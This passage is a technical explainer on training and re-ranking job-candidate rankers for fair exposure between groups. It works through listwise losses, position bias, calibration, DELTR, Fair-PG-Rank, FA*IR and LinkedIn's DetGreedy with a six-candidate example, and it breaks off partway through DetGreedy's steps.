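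B1 and B2 both get a push down even though they are qualified. Lowering B1's score improves the smoothed ranks of A1 and A2, and the discount makes their positions worth more than B1's. Group B as a whole moves down by 0.13, as it did under LambdaRank. With a gentler curve (β = 1), all four qualified candidates get a push up. Developers usually choose β for accuracy, but it can also determine whether the next training step raises or lowers a qualified group B candidate's score.

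*Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared hinge instead of the logistic curve. It also shows how the two routes connect, because 1 divided by a top-one probability is a rough smoothed rank. This rank is very rough when scores are close together, and comes to 4.7 for A1 and 7.1 for B2.

Smoothed ranks require comparing everyone with everyone, so the cost grows with n², and not with n as it does for ListNet.

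A third method combines the two ideas. The average NDCG over orderings drawn from a Plackett-Luce model changes smoothly with the scores, so a developer can train on that average by sampling. To draw an ordering, the developer adds a certain kind of random noise to the scores and sorts them. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, improved the estimate by counting, at each position, every candidate who could have come next instead of only the one drawn. With 100 samples per query, their method reached an NDCG@10 of 0.482 on a web-search dataset, against 0.456 for an earlier algorithm that became unstable in long training runs. The computation is proportional to the number of samples times the number of positions times the number of candidates, n. With 100 samples, ten positions and 125 candidates, each vacancy requires 125,000 terms.

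### The rest of the list, and why it has to be complete

In a listwise loss, each candidate's contribution depends on everyone else on the list. Removing A3 would raise B2's top-one probability from 0.141 to 0.168, even though B2's score and label would stay the same. B2's pointwise loss and the pairwise loss for B2 and B3 would not change.

However, one bad label affects the training signal for the whole list. Suppose the recruiter reads only the first three CVs and contacts all three candidates, and the system records a 0 for everyone below them. The push on B2 changes from +0.070 to −0.052. The pushes on the others change too, and group B as a whole moves down by 0.019 instead of up by 0.058.

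Leaving out the unread candidates avoids the false 0 but leaves a list of three people who all have label 1. ListNet then pushes their scores together and learns nothing about B2. If the recruiter contacted no one for a vacancy, the list has no positive label and the softmax loss cannot use it. Dropping such vacancies could remove whole occupations from the training data where suitable people are rare.

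The labels within a list also have to be comparable. If two recruiters share a vacancy and one contacts people far more readily, the model treats that difference as a difference between candidates. Graded labels can amplify such differences, because ListNet's target depends on e^label. With grades from 1 to 5, like Indeed's, a candidate graded 5 has a target about 55 times that of one graded 1. Differences between vacancies matter less, since the targets for each list add up to 1.

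### Position bias in the logs

Contact records reflect the old ranker's order as well as the recruiters' judgement, so LinkedIn shuffled the results it used to compare pointwise and pairwise training. This position bias affects all three approaches, but it is a particular problem for a listwise loss, which treats every label on the list as accurate.

LinkedIn's engineers also used a form of shuffling for people search, as *Personalized Expertise Search at LinkedIn* (2016) describes. They reordered the top results by a number computed from each member's ID, regardless of how well the member fit the search. This gives the person searching a worse list.

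Developers can instead estimate how likely a reader was to see each position, and weight the records accordingly. If recruiters read the fifth CV 39% of the time, each contact at rank 5 counts 1/0.39, or about 2.6 times. Li (2020), in *Handling Position Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Hotels Search*, refined this at Tripadvisor by assuming that a user who clicks on a hotel has seen all the hotels above it, and using estimates only for the ones below. This produced better rankings in a live test. In the example of the recruiter who stopped after three CVs, this method would give little weight to B2's 0. It still could not show that B2 was qualified, because the records contain no contact with B2 to weight.

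Companies also use two-tower models, which learn the effect of position and the suitability of the candidate together:

P(contact) = σ(effect of the rank + suitability of the candidate)

After training, the developer discards the first part and ranks by the second. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this fails. If B2 always appeared at rank 5 and no other candidate did, adding 1 to the effect of rank 5 and subtracting 1 from B2's suitability would fit the records equally well. The data have to contain the same candidates, or at least candidates with similar features, at different ranks.

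This condition matters for fairness between groups. If the old ranker kept one group low, and that group's CVs differ from those ranked higher, the logs cannot show whether recruiters ignored its members because of their position or their qualifications. Hager and colleagues also found that a strong old ranker does no harm if the model describes users' behaviour correctly, but that the logs amplify the model's errors if those errors correlate with where items appeared.

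Correcting for bias in clicks doesn't always help in practice. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of four correction methods beat training on the raw clicks in the original experiments on a large dataset from the search engine Baidu.

### Giving the scores a scale again

Like the pairwise losses, ListNet, ListMLE and smoothed NDCG do not change when every score on a list shifts by a constant, so the scores can end up far from actual probabilities. In *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, Bai, Jagerman and colleagues (2022) trained the same neural network with different losses on three web-search datasets. On one dataset, the softmax loss gave a cross-entropy of 23.8, compared with 0.60 for pointwise training.

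The simplest repair adds the two losses together, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L = (1 − α) × pointwise loss + α × listwise loss

Recommender systems still use this design, including the one in *OneRank* (2026). Bai and colleagues point out that the two terms conflict. Suppose two candidates have true chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of being suitable. The pointwise term is lowest when their raw scores differ by 2.20, the difference in log-odds. The softmax term is lowest when they differ by 0.59, the logarithm of 0.9/0.5, so no pair of scores minimizes both terms.

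Their solution converts each raw score to a probability p with the logistic function before applying the listwise term:

listwise term = −(1/C) Σ yᵢ · log(pᵢ / Σ pⱼ), where C is the number of candidates with label 1

Both terms are now lowest when p equals the true chance. The table shows NDCG@10 on the test data, with the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual shares of good results, in brackets:

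| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise only | 0.463 (0.12) | 0.685 (0.18) | 0.656 (0.03) |
| Softmax only | 0.458 (0.55) | 0.699 (0.25) | 0.684 (0.96) |
| Simple sum | 0.467 (0.15) | 0.701 (0.19) | 0.686 (0.03) |
| Compatible version | 0.468 (0.13) | 0.705 (0.16) | 0.690 (0.02) |

With the scale restored, NDCG here was 0.006 to 0.010 higher than with the softmax loss alone. On YouTube's search engine, the compatible version raised NDCG@10 by 0.13% over a pointwise model in offline tests. In a live test, it raised the share of clicks from search by 0.66%, and YouTube deployed it.

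A larger and more recent comparison, in *MLPlatt* (Bajger, Dusek and colleagues, 2026), used 200 million search listings from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. The compatible loss gave a slightly lower NDCG, about 0.506, against 0.508 for a ranker trained on a LambdaRank-style loss and calibrated afterwards. Calibration differed much more, with an error of about 0.038 for the compatible loss and 0.002 for the other ranker. Each team tested its own method on data it chose, so the two results don't settle which approach is better, but the effect on NDCG was small in both.

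The choice among pointwise, pairwise and listwise training may also matter more as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) compared the three in language models that read a query and a document together. As the models got larger, pairwise training improved the ranking but worsened cross-entropy, while pointwise and listwise training kept improving cross-entropy. The paper recommends pointwise or listwise training when calibration matters.

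Calibrating afterwards can leave the order of candidates unchanged, which limits its use for fairness. The method of Bajger and colleagues feeds the ranker's score into a second, smaller model, along with features of the search such as the query and the user's device. The second model uses no features of the items, and a penalty keeps its output rising with the score, so the order within each list stays the same. In hiring, an employer could then use one cut-off for all vacancies, but A3 would still rank above B2. Calibrating each group separately could change that order, but the system would need to know each candidate's group whenever a recruiter searched.

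## Enforcing fair exposure over the whole list

A listwise loss uses all the scores for a vacancy at once, so a developer can add an exposure term for how the list divides attention between groups. This term covers everyone on the list, whereas the pair tests skip pairs with equal labels and so passed the order A1, A2, B1, B2, A3, B3.

### Exposure as a budget

A list of a given length has a fixed total exposure. In the six-candidate example the total is 3.305, of which group A gets 2.062 and group B gets 1.243. Anyone who moves up takes exposure from the people they pass, so a fairness rule has to specify how to divide the total.

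Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, propose three rules. Each one requires some quantity to be equal for both groups. Relevance here means the chance that a candidate suits the employer, and expected clicks are exposure multiplied by relevance. The last column gives group B's value divided by group A's in the original ranking, with the model's scores standing in for relevance:

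| Rule | What must be equal | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average exposure | 0.60 |
| Disparate treatment | Average exposure divided by average relevance | 0.87 |
| Disparate impact | Average expected clicks divided by average relevance | 0.59 |

Lawyers use the last two names for different things, and neither rule is the same as the impact ratio, which compares selection rates.

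The disparate impact figure is close to the parity figure because clicks rise with relevance, so dividing clicks by relevance leaves roughly the exposure. If the 0/1 labels replace the scores, the disparate impact figure equals the exposure ratio among qualified candidates, 0.54.

The disparate treatment figure of 0.87 looks mild because the model scores group B too low, and the rule then allows B less exposure for having low scores. Using the labels instead of the scores lowers the figure to 0.60. However, if B2's label is wrong because past recruiters overlooked B2, group B's average label is half of A's and the figure rises to 1.21, so an auditor would conclude that B gets more exposure than it deserves.

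Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not depend on relevance, but for the same reason it can make rankings much less useful. Singh and Joachims give an example of three men and three women applying for a software job. The men suit about 80% of employers and the women about 77%. Ranking by relevance puts all three men first, so the women get 45% less exposure because of a three-point difference in suitability. Enforcing parity lowers the DCG only from 3.819 to 3.803. But if the women suited 1% to 3% of employers, parity would still produce the same rankings, and roughly every second person on the list would be unsuitable.

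### Why one ranking is not enough

An equal split of the total exposure gives each group 1.652. The group that holds first place gets 1 from that position, and its total is 1.743 even if its other two members rank fifth and sixth. No single ranking of these six people can therefore meet the parity rule.

A mix of rankings can. Suppose the system shows one of these two lists, each half of the time:

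- A1, B1, B2, A2, B3, A3
- B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, B3

Each list has an exposure ratio of 0.85, but on average both groups get the same exposure, 0.551 per candidate. The four qualified people fill the top four places in both lists, so both have an NDCG of 1, and equal exposure does not reduce accuracy in this example.

In general, Singh and Joachims find the best mix by solving for the probability that each candidate holds each rank. Six candidates need 36 probabilities. Each candidate's probabilities must add up to 1, and so must each rank's. The expected DCG and each group's expected exposure are weighted sums of these probabilities, so a standard linear program can find the probabilities that give the highest expected DCG while satisfying the rule. A second step turns them into a mix of ordinary rankings, and the system draws one for each search. The parity solution for the software job mixes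 only two rankings. A slate of 100 people needs 10,000 probabilities, and the mix may need up to 9,802 rankings.

Two recruiters running the same search can therefore see different lists. Singh and Joachims suggest choosing the list using a code based on the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

The guarantee holds on average, and in hiring that average may cover very few views. If one recruiter handles each vacancy, as at Jobindex, that recruiter sees only one of the lists for the job. Exposure then evens out over many vacancies, which helps the group but not the person who was placed low for the job they wanted.

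### DELTR: a penalty on top-one exposure

Solving a linear program for every search requires the system to know each candidate's group at that moment. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, moved the correction into training. Their method, DELTR, adds a penalty to the ListNet loss:

L = ListNet loss + γ × max(0, exposure of A − exposure of B)²

B is the group the developer has chosen to protect, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only while B's exposure is below A's, so it never pushes B down.

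DELTR measures a candidate's exposure by its top-one probability, the chance of coming first, which ListNet already computes. In the six-candidate example, the averages are (0.211 + 0.191 + 0.156) / 3 = 0.186 for group A and (0.173 + 0.141 + 0.128) / 3 = 0.147 for group B. The ratio of B to A is 0.79, while measuring exposure by actual rank gives 0.60.

The penalty understates the gap here because the scores are so close that each candidate has a similar chance of coming first. If the scores were ten times as far apart, the top-one ratio would be 0.11, but the ranking's exposure ratio would still be 0.60.

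This lets the model reduce the penalty without improving any candidate's position. Halving all six scores leaves the order unchanged but raises the top-one ratio from 0.79 to 0.89 and cuts the penalty by three quarters. The ListNet loss, which should counteract this, rises by only 0.5%. A developer who trains with DELTR should check exposure by rank afterwards rather than rely on a falling penalty.

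The penalty does not depend on labels either. It pushes each member of B up in proportion to their top-one probability, so the unqualified B3 gets about three quarters of the push that B1 gets. Only the ListNet part of the loss takes their qualifications into account.

γ may need to be large because the penalty can be much smaller than the ListNet loss. In the example, the penalty is 0.0015 and the loss is 1.77, so γ would have to be about 1,200 to give them equal weight. Longer lists make each top-one probability smaller, which tends to shrink the penalty further. Zehlike and colleagues used values of γ from 3,000 to 50 million. They set γ by comparing the sizes of the two terms and say that a systematic method is still needed.

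Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2019), in *FAIRSEARCH*, released DELTR as a plug-in for the search engine Elasticsearch and planned to demonstrate it on a set of résumés. The plug-in rescores only the top results of an ordinary text search (1,000 in the sample code). Anyone the text search leaves out gets no exposure, however large γ is.

### When ignoring the protected attribute helps

Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo ran five experiments on three datasets to test many employers' assumption that a model is fair if it never sees gender or race. They compared ListNet without the protected attribute, ListNet with it, and DELTR, which also had it as an input.

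| Ranking task and protected group | Without the attribute | With the attribute, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on a topic, women | Most accurate, nearly equal exposure | All women at the bottom, experts included |
| Engineering students by grades, women | Slightly less accurate, much more exposure for women | Among the most accurate, women placed lower than their grades deserved |
| Engineering students by grades, public schools | Among the worst on accuracy and exposure | Among the best on both |
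| Law students by grades, women | Slightly less accurate | Slightly more accurate, large loss of exposure for women |
| Law students by grades, Black students | Most accurate, Black students a little lower | All Black students at the bottom |

The expert search used mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, the same source as one of the pairwise tests. The researchers introduced the bias themselves by ordering each topic's training list as male experts, female experts, male non-experts and female non-experts. Gender therefore added only bias to the training data, and removing gender was the right repair. This is the most favourable case for ignoring the attribute. Real hiring records rarely resemble it, because a bias against women can also reach a model through career gaps, job titles or hobbies.

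The engineering students came from one university, about 675 a year over five years. Students from public schools had lower scores on the admission test, but they got better university grades than private-school students with the same test score. The researchers attribute this to weaker teaching in that country's public schools, which means students there need more ability or determination to reach the same score. A model without data on the type of school scores these students too low. An employer who ranks applicants by a test score could make the same mistake with people who had less chance to prepare for the test.

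DELTR did reasonably well in all five experiments. In the expert search, a large γ brought its results close to those of the gender-blind model, and both accuracy and women's exposure increased. Public-school students already had more exposure, so the one-sided penalty did not change the ranking. Among engineering students, raising women's exposure above what the gender-blind model gave them reduced accuracy, because women's first-year grades were lower on average.

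An employer cannot know in advance whether hiding the attribute will help. That depends on whether the same CV means the same thing for both groups, and checking this requires group data that many employers avoid collecting.

### Counting only the top of the list

Top-one probabilities give some exposure to everyone, including people whom no recruiter will reach. Zhang and colleagues define a version of exposure that counts only the top K places. Each group's exposure is the sum of the top-one probabilities of its members in the top K, divided by the size of the whole group. For the first three places in the example, this gives 0.134 for group A and 0.058 for group B. The ratio of B to A is 0.43, compared with 0.79 over the whole list.

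Like NDCG, membership of the top K changes in jumps, so the method needs a smooth substitute. It first estimates the score of the person in place K + 1 and uses it as a cut-off. Each candidate then gets a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as their score passes the cut-off, and the penalty is the squared difference between the groups' weighted exposures. In practice, the researchers hold these weights fixed when they compute the slope, so training doesn't directly reward lifting someone over the cut-off, only raising the exposure of people who already have a substantial weight.

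The experiments tested the method on film recommendations. One dataset had 20 million ratings by 138,000 users, and the groups were either horror films and the rest, or documentaries and the rest. The other was a sample of Netflix ratings, split into films from before 1990 and later ones. For K of 50, 100 and 200, the method gave a higher NDCG than DELTR and four other earlier approaches at the same level of disparity. It also beat a version of itself that penalised the gap over the whole list. The method trains on the same disparity measure that was used in the comparison, which gave it an advantage over the older methods.

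The measure is still a poor guide to a shortlist, because it keeps the top-one probabilities. Suppose B1's score rises to 3 and the other five scores stay the same. The order becomes B1, A1, A2, A3, B2, B3. In the top four, group B's exposure is 0.225 and group A's is 0.073, because of B1. A recruiter who contacts the top four would contact all three A candidates and one B candidate. DELTR's penalty would be zero, and the two-sided top-K penalty would push group B down.

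Zhang and colleagues list other limits. The method handles only two groups, equalises exposure regardless of merit, and has many settings to tune.

### Training a random ranking policy

The mix of rankings that Singh and Joachims proposed in 2018 comes after scoring, so it inherits whatever the model has got wrong. A year later they put the mix inside the model. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, train the model as a ranking policy, which gives each possible order a probability instead of producing one order. The policy is a Plackett-Luce model, so higher scores make a candidate more likely to come early. The training objective is:

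average NDCG − λ × average disparity in exposure

Both averages run over the rankings that the policy might draw, so they change smoothly with the scores. The training procedure, a policy gradient, works by trial:

1. Draw a batch of rankings for a vacancy from the current policy.
2. Compute the NDCG of each one and subtract the batch average.
3. Adjust the model to make the above-average rankings more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

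The same steps reduce the disparity, because exposure is also an average over rankings. Singh and Joachims call the method Fair-PG-Rank.

With the original six scores, a Plackett-Luce policy gives group B about 94% as much exposure per candidate as group A, but only because the scores are so close that the order is nearly random. The average NDCG drops from 0.983 to about 0.88. A better policy would give the four qualified people equal high scores and the other two much lower ones. The exposure ratio would then be 1 and the NDCG would be close to 1. Training adjusts the model toward scores like these, as far as the features allow.

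The fairness holds only if the employer keeps drawing rankings at random from the policy. Suppose training ends with scores of 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 for A1, A2, B1 and B2. When rankings are drawn at random using these scores, the four candidates have almost the same chance of each position. But if an engineer sorts the candidates by score, every recruiter sees A1, A2, B1, B2, and the exposure ratio returns to 0.64.

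Fair-PG-Rank links exposure to merit. Singh and Joachims point out that exposure often cannot be exactly proportional to merit. If the women in the software example suited 1% to 3% of employers, they would deserve about a fortieth of the men's exposure, but the last three people in a list of six still get 55% as much exposure as the first three. The constraint therefore stops the group with more merit from getting more exposure per unit of merit than the other group, but allows the reverse.

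They also found that training under the constraint could identify and avoid biased features. If one feature underrates group B, the model can learn to rely on it less, which a method that only reorders finished scores cannot do.

### When merit comes from clicks

Merit-based rules require a measure of merit, but most companies have only records of clicks and contacts. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (Yadav, Du and Joachims, 2019) extends the policy-gradient approach to these records. Its method, FULTR, corrects for position bias with the same inverse weighting used in ordinary listwise training.

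The correction fails if a developer simply plugs it into the earlier fairness rules. Those rules divide exposure by merit, and dividing by an estimate that is right on average does not give a result that is right on average. Yadav and colleagues therefore multiply instead:

disparity = merit of B × exposure of A − merit of A × exposure of B

Merit and exposure are totals for each group. In the example, both groups have a merit of 2, so the disparity is 2 × 2.062 − 2 × 1.243 = 1.64 and group A is overexposed. If past recruiters overlooked B2, group B's labelled merit is 1 and the disparity becomes 2.062 − 2.486 = −0.42, which makes group B appear overexposed. FULTR limits the square of the disparity, so training on that wrong label would take exposure away from group B. Fair-PG-Rank's constraint is one-sided, so it would not be violated and would have no effect.

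Inverse weighting can correct B2's label if recruiters missed B2 because they rarely read that far down the list, and if the records include contacts with people at similar ranks. It can't correct the label if a recruiter read B2's CV and passed over it out of prejudice. FULTR's basic click model assumes that users click on everything relevant they look at, so it would treat B2 as unsuitable. A refinement allows for random noise in the clicks, but this doesn't account for prejudice, which is systematic.

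FULTR also averages the disparity over all queries before squaring it. A system could overexpose group A for engineering jobs and group B for nursing jobs, and the two disparities would cancel, even though a candidate gains nothing from ranking first for a job they cannot do. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar objection to an earlier proposal that balanced exposure across searches, because a system might make up the difference on searches where the extra exposure is inappropriate.

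### Making exposure easy to train on

Earlier policy-gradient methods needed custom code for each measure. The method of Oosterhuis and colleagues, introduced in the discussion of listwise learning, first estimates how much exposure each item gets and then applies any smooth loss to those estimates. A developer can write a fairness loss in about three lines, and standard software computes the gradients.

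The researchers tested three fairness losses on two web-search datasets, each with 30,000 or more queries. The losses penalised differences in exposure relative to relevance between single documents, not between groups. With 100 or more sampled rankings per query, the new method's results hardly differed from those of a simpler policy gradient. On one dataset, one of the losses was 0.998 for both methods. On the other, it was 0.709 for the new method and 0.706 for the simpler one, where lower is better. The new method was usually ahead with only two samples, but its advantage is mostly convenience.

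These figures, and the NDCG@10 of 0.482 reported earlier, come from experiments that used an incorrect formula for the slope of exposure. Oosterhuis and colleagues found the error while preparing the final version of their paper. They published a corrected formula but had no time to repeat the experiments.

### Comparing the loss families

Diaz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice of loss affects exposure. They trained the same neural network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on MSLR-WEB10k, a set of 10,000 web-search queries with pages graded on a five-point scale, and changed only the loss. The pointwise version used squared error, and the pairwise version used cross-entropy on pairs. Two other versions trained on exposure itself, one aiming for equal exposure among equally relevant pages and the other for equal exposure among groups of pages.

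To form the groups, the researchers sorted pages into three bands by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They turned every model into a random policy with Plackett-Luce sampling and varied the amount of randomness. More randomness spreads exposure more evenly but puts less of it on relevant pages. The score is the area under the curve that traces this trade-off, and higher is better:

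| Training loss | Equal exposure among equally relevant pages | Demographic parity between PageRank bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.229 | 0.112 |
| Pairwise | 0.229 | 0.108 |
| Exposure | 0.238 | 0.141 |
| Group parity | – | 0.178 |

Diaz and colleagues had expected pairwise training to do worse than pointwise, because Plackett-Luce sampling needs scores with a meaningful scale and pairwise training does not provide one. The choice between them made no difference to equal exposure among equally relevant pages. Parity between the bands differed by only 0.004 between pointwise and pairwise training, while adding a group term to the loss improved it by 0.066 over pointwise, about 16 times as much.

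This 2020 result is about web pages, and three things limit how far it applies to people. The model had PageRank as an input, whereas a hiring model usually has to infer gender or ethnicity from other features. The people who graded the pages had no obvious reason to be prejudiced against a PageRank band, so the labels did not have the bias that makes merit so hard to measure in hiring. The result also assumes that a reader's attention halves at each rank, which does not describe a recruiter who opens 24 CVs from a slate. Under that assumption, the exposure ratio in the six-candidate example is 0.21 instead of 0.60.

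The comparison also has no ordinary listwise loss such as ListNet, so it cannot show whether listwise training without a fairness term spreads exposure better than pointwise or pairwise training.

Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank*, made a later comparison on data about people. They turned three classification datasets into ranking tasks, each with 500 training lists and 100 test lists of ten people, about four of them relevant. The labels were an income above $50,000, reoffending, and good credit. The groups were men and women in the income and credit data, and racial groups in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The table shows the fairest result that each method reached, as NDCG with the gap between the groups' average exposures in brackets:

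| Method | Income | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their robust method | 0.839 (0.031) | 0.789 (0.032) | 0.912 (0.029) |
| Fair-PG-Rank | 0.721 (0.068) | 0.696 (0.030) | 0.838 (0.031) |
| DELTR | 0.869 (0.155) | 0.815 (0.160) | 0.933 (0.128) |
| Regression, then the linear program | 0.896 (0.149) | 0.818 (0.158) | 0.927 (0.108) |

The robust method trains the ranker on the labels that make its ranking score worst, among those that match the averages in the training data. Its gaps between groups were about as small as Fair-PG-Rank's or smaller, and it lost much less NDCG.

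DELTR left gaps four to five times as large as the robust method's, even with penalty weights as high as one million. This is consistent with the weakness of the top-one penalty, which can shrink while the order stays the same.

The last row is harder to believe because the linear program can equalise expected exposure exactly. The remaining gap of 0.15 suggests that the researchers set its fairness weight too low. They tried weights only up to 0.2 for the linear program and up to 10 for their own method, although the two scales may not be comparable.

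In the income data, people who earn more than $50,000 count as relevant, so a ranking that reproduces the pay gap between men and women gets a high NDCG. Some of the accuracy that the fairer methods lost may have come from reproducing that gap.

The robust method also lacks the main practical advantage of correcting in training. It solves a new optimisation problem for each list at search time, with the fairness term included, so it needs each person's group label. Fair-PG-Rank and DELTR need group labels for the fairness term only during training. However, a model that takes the attribute as an input, as DELTR did in its experiments, needs it for every candidate it scores.

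## Corrections before training and after scoring

Adding a fairness term to the loss requires retraining the ranker, which an employer who buys a finished one usually can't do. The developer can also alter the examples before training, or someone can re-rank the candidates, meaning change their order after the model has scored them.

### Altering the training data

Changing the data, like adding a fairness term to the loss, often requires people's gender or ethnicity only in the training records. In 2024, Rus, Yates and de Rijke tested three such methods on recruitment data in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*:

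- CIF-Rank estimates how much gender affects each feature and the final score. It then shifts each person's data to what it would have been if they belonged to a chosen reference group.
- LFR replaces each person's data with a blend of ten typical profiles. It picks the profiles so that men and women map to each one in equal proportions, while the blend stays close to the original data and still predicts the label.
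- iFair also uses typical profiles, but its aim is to keep people similar after the change if they were similar before it, leaving gender aside. It has no explicit target for groups.

The researchers trained RankNet, the pairwise method, on the altered data without gender as an input. One dataset, BIOS, holds web biographies from 28 occupations. The other comes from the job platform XING and has 40 profiles for each job title. For comparison they also ran FA\*IR, a re-ranking method that guarantees one group a minimum share (p) of the top places. The table shows averages for the top ten places:

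| Method | XING: NDCG@10 | XING: under-represented gender | BIOS: NDCG@10 | BIOS: under-represented gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.57 | 30% | 0.86 | 20% |
| CIF-Rank | 0.79 | 32% | 0.93 | 22% |
| LFR | 0.70 | 32% | 0.77 | 26% |
| iFair | 0.97 | 30% | 0.52 | 27% |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.98 | 38% | 0.98 | 33% |
| FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | 0.93 | 38% | 0.90 | 77% |

Altering the data moved the shares by at most seven points, and the averages combine increases and decreases across occupations. On BIOS, LFR raised the under-represented gender's share in 20 occupations and lowered it in seven. On XING, iFair raised it in 14 of 44 occupations and lowered it in 20.

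Rus and colleagues trace some of the failures to CIF-Rank's estimates, because the bias sometimes ran in a different direction in the training data than in the test data. The XING lists are also very short. Holding out 40% of 40 profiles leaves 16 people to rank, so a top ten includes most of them and its gender balance can hardly change.

The NDCG columns deserve little weight. The labels came from a formula (on BIOS, the similarity between a biography and the job title) and not from recruiters, so NDCG measures agreement with that formula. FA\*IR's NDCG is also 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the unaltered ranker, which suggests that FA\*IR reordered the formula's own scores, not RankNet's output.

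A developer can also leave the records unchanged and adjust how much each one counts. *A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (Sonoda, 2021) does this for training pairs. The method assumes that the recorded preferences are a distorted version of unbiased ones, and that the distortion is the smallest that would produce the observed disparity. Under these assumptions, weighting the pairs undoes the distortion. If past recruiters favoured group A, pairs in which a candidate from group B was preferred to one from group A get more weight, and pairs with the opposite preference get less.

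Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so the developer trains a model, adjusts the weights and trains again until the result settles. Any ranker that accepts weighted pairs can use the method. But the argument for the method depends entirely on the assumption, which the developer can't confirm from the records.

### Testing every prefix of a list

Re-ranking needs a rule for when a list is unbalanced enough to change. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) bases this rule on a statistical test. Its motivating example is a XING search for copywriters in which women made up 27% of the top 40, but the first woman was at rank 7.

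For every prefix of the list (the top one, the top two, the top three and so on), the test counts the members of the protected group and computes the probability of getting that few or fewer if each place were filled independently at random, with probability p of choosing someone from that group. The list fails if this probability is at or below a threshold α for any prefix. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a list needs at least one protected candidate in the top five and two in the top nine. The copywriter list fails at rank 5.

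Testing many prefixes makes a fair list more likely to fail at least one test by chance, so each test has to be stricter. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 10% with p = 0.5 requires a threshold for each prefix of about 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.010 for a list of 1,000. For some short lists, no threshold gives exactly the desired rate. Zehlike and colleagues found none for a list of 40 with p = 0.4, for example.

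When a list fails, the FA\*IR algorithm rebuilds it:

1. Sort the protected candidates and everyone else into two queues by score.
2. Compute the minimum number of protected candidates for each prefix.
3. At each place, if the minimum requires a protected candidate, take the best one from that queue. Otherwise take the best remaining candidate from either queue.

People in the same group keep their relative order. Only people ranked below a lower-scoring member of the protected group lose out, and this loss is measured for each person.

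*FA\*IR* covers one protected group. *Fair top-k ranking with multiple protected groups* extends it to several by replacing the binomial test with a multinomial one, which takes more memory and computing time.

The coin also doesn't account for the size of the pool. After two As have taken the top places in the six-candidate example, three of the remaining four candidates are Bs, so the next is more likely to be a B than under the coin model. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin with random draws from the actual candidates. The difference becomes noticeable once a prefix covers more than about a tenth of the pool.

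To set the threshold, their method shuffles the candidates many times and records the lowest probability of any prefix in each shuffle. The score is the share of shuffles whose lowest probability is at least as low as the real list's, and the list fails if its score is below α. A failing list then goes through the FA\*IR algorithm, with minimums from the new test.

In one group of 56 university students, 58% came from poorer families, and a ranking by grades placed them lower than their share of the group implied. Only 4.1% of random shuffles of the students were as unbalanced, so the ranking failed the fairness test at the 10% significance level.

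### What one short list can prove

The next table applies both tests to the original ranking of the six candidates, with B as the protected group and p = 0.5:

| Places counted | Bs among them | Chance of so few Bs, coin | Chance of so few Bs, drawing from the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
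| 6 | 3 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

No prefix has a probability near 0.1, and the whole list scores 0.30 on the shuffling test, so the list passes both tests, although its exposure ratio of 0.60 is close to the worst possible. The 0.20 in the second row is the probability that a random order leaves group B out of the top two, since three of the 15 ways to choose two people from six contain only As.

The most lopsided order, with all As above all Bs, passes FA\*IR's test at the 10% level, because three fair coin flips would all pick group A with probability 0.125. The finite-pool test rejects this order, with a p-value of 0.05, but would reject no other order of these six candidates at the 10% level.

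A pass on a short list is therefore almost no evidence of fairness, and one bad-looking list is weak evidence of bias, so an audit needs many vacancies. Under random ordering, the chance that two such vacancies both have all-A top twos is 0.04, and the chance that three do is 0.008. These probabilities apply only if the auditor counts every vacancy, because someone who searches through hundreds and reports the three worst will find such lists even when the ordering is random.

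Suppose a ranker leaves B out of the top two in 40% of vacancies like this one, twice as often as chance. If an auditor checks ten vacancies and flags the ranker when at least five have only A candidates in the top two, the risk of a false alarm is 3%, but the chance of detecting this ranker is only 37%. With 35 vacancies and a threshold of 12, the false-alarm risk is still about 3% and the chance of detection rises to about 80%.

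Real vacancies differ in size and in the mix of applicants, so the auditor can calculate the expected number of Bs in the top k and its variance for each vacancy, then add up each across all vacancies. For 35 vacancies like the example, a random order would put an average of 35 Bs in the 70 top-two places, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so 25 Bs would be a clear shortfall.

A shortfall does not prove discrimination, because a gap in relevant experience would produce the same numbers. Random order is the right benchmark only if the groups are equally qualified. Pooling occupations can also cancel out opposite disparities, as FULTR's averaging can, so it makes sense to examine each occupation separately as well.

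### DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking rule

LinkedIn chose a simpler rule with no significance test. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe DetGreedy, which keeps each group's share close to a target at every depth of the list. For recruiter search, the target is the gender mix of everyone who matches the search. The rule fills one place at a time:

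1. Multiply each group's target share by the number of places filled so far, including the current one. Round down to get the group's minimum and up to get its maximum.
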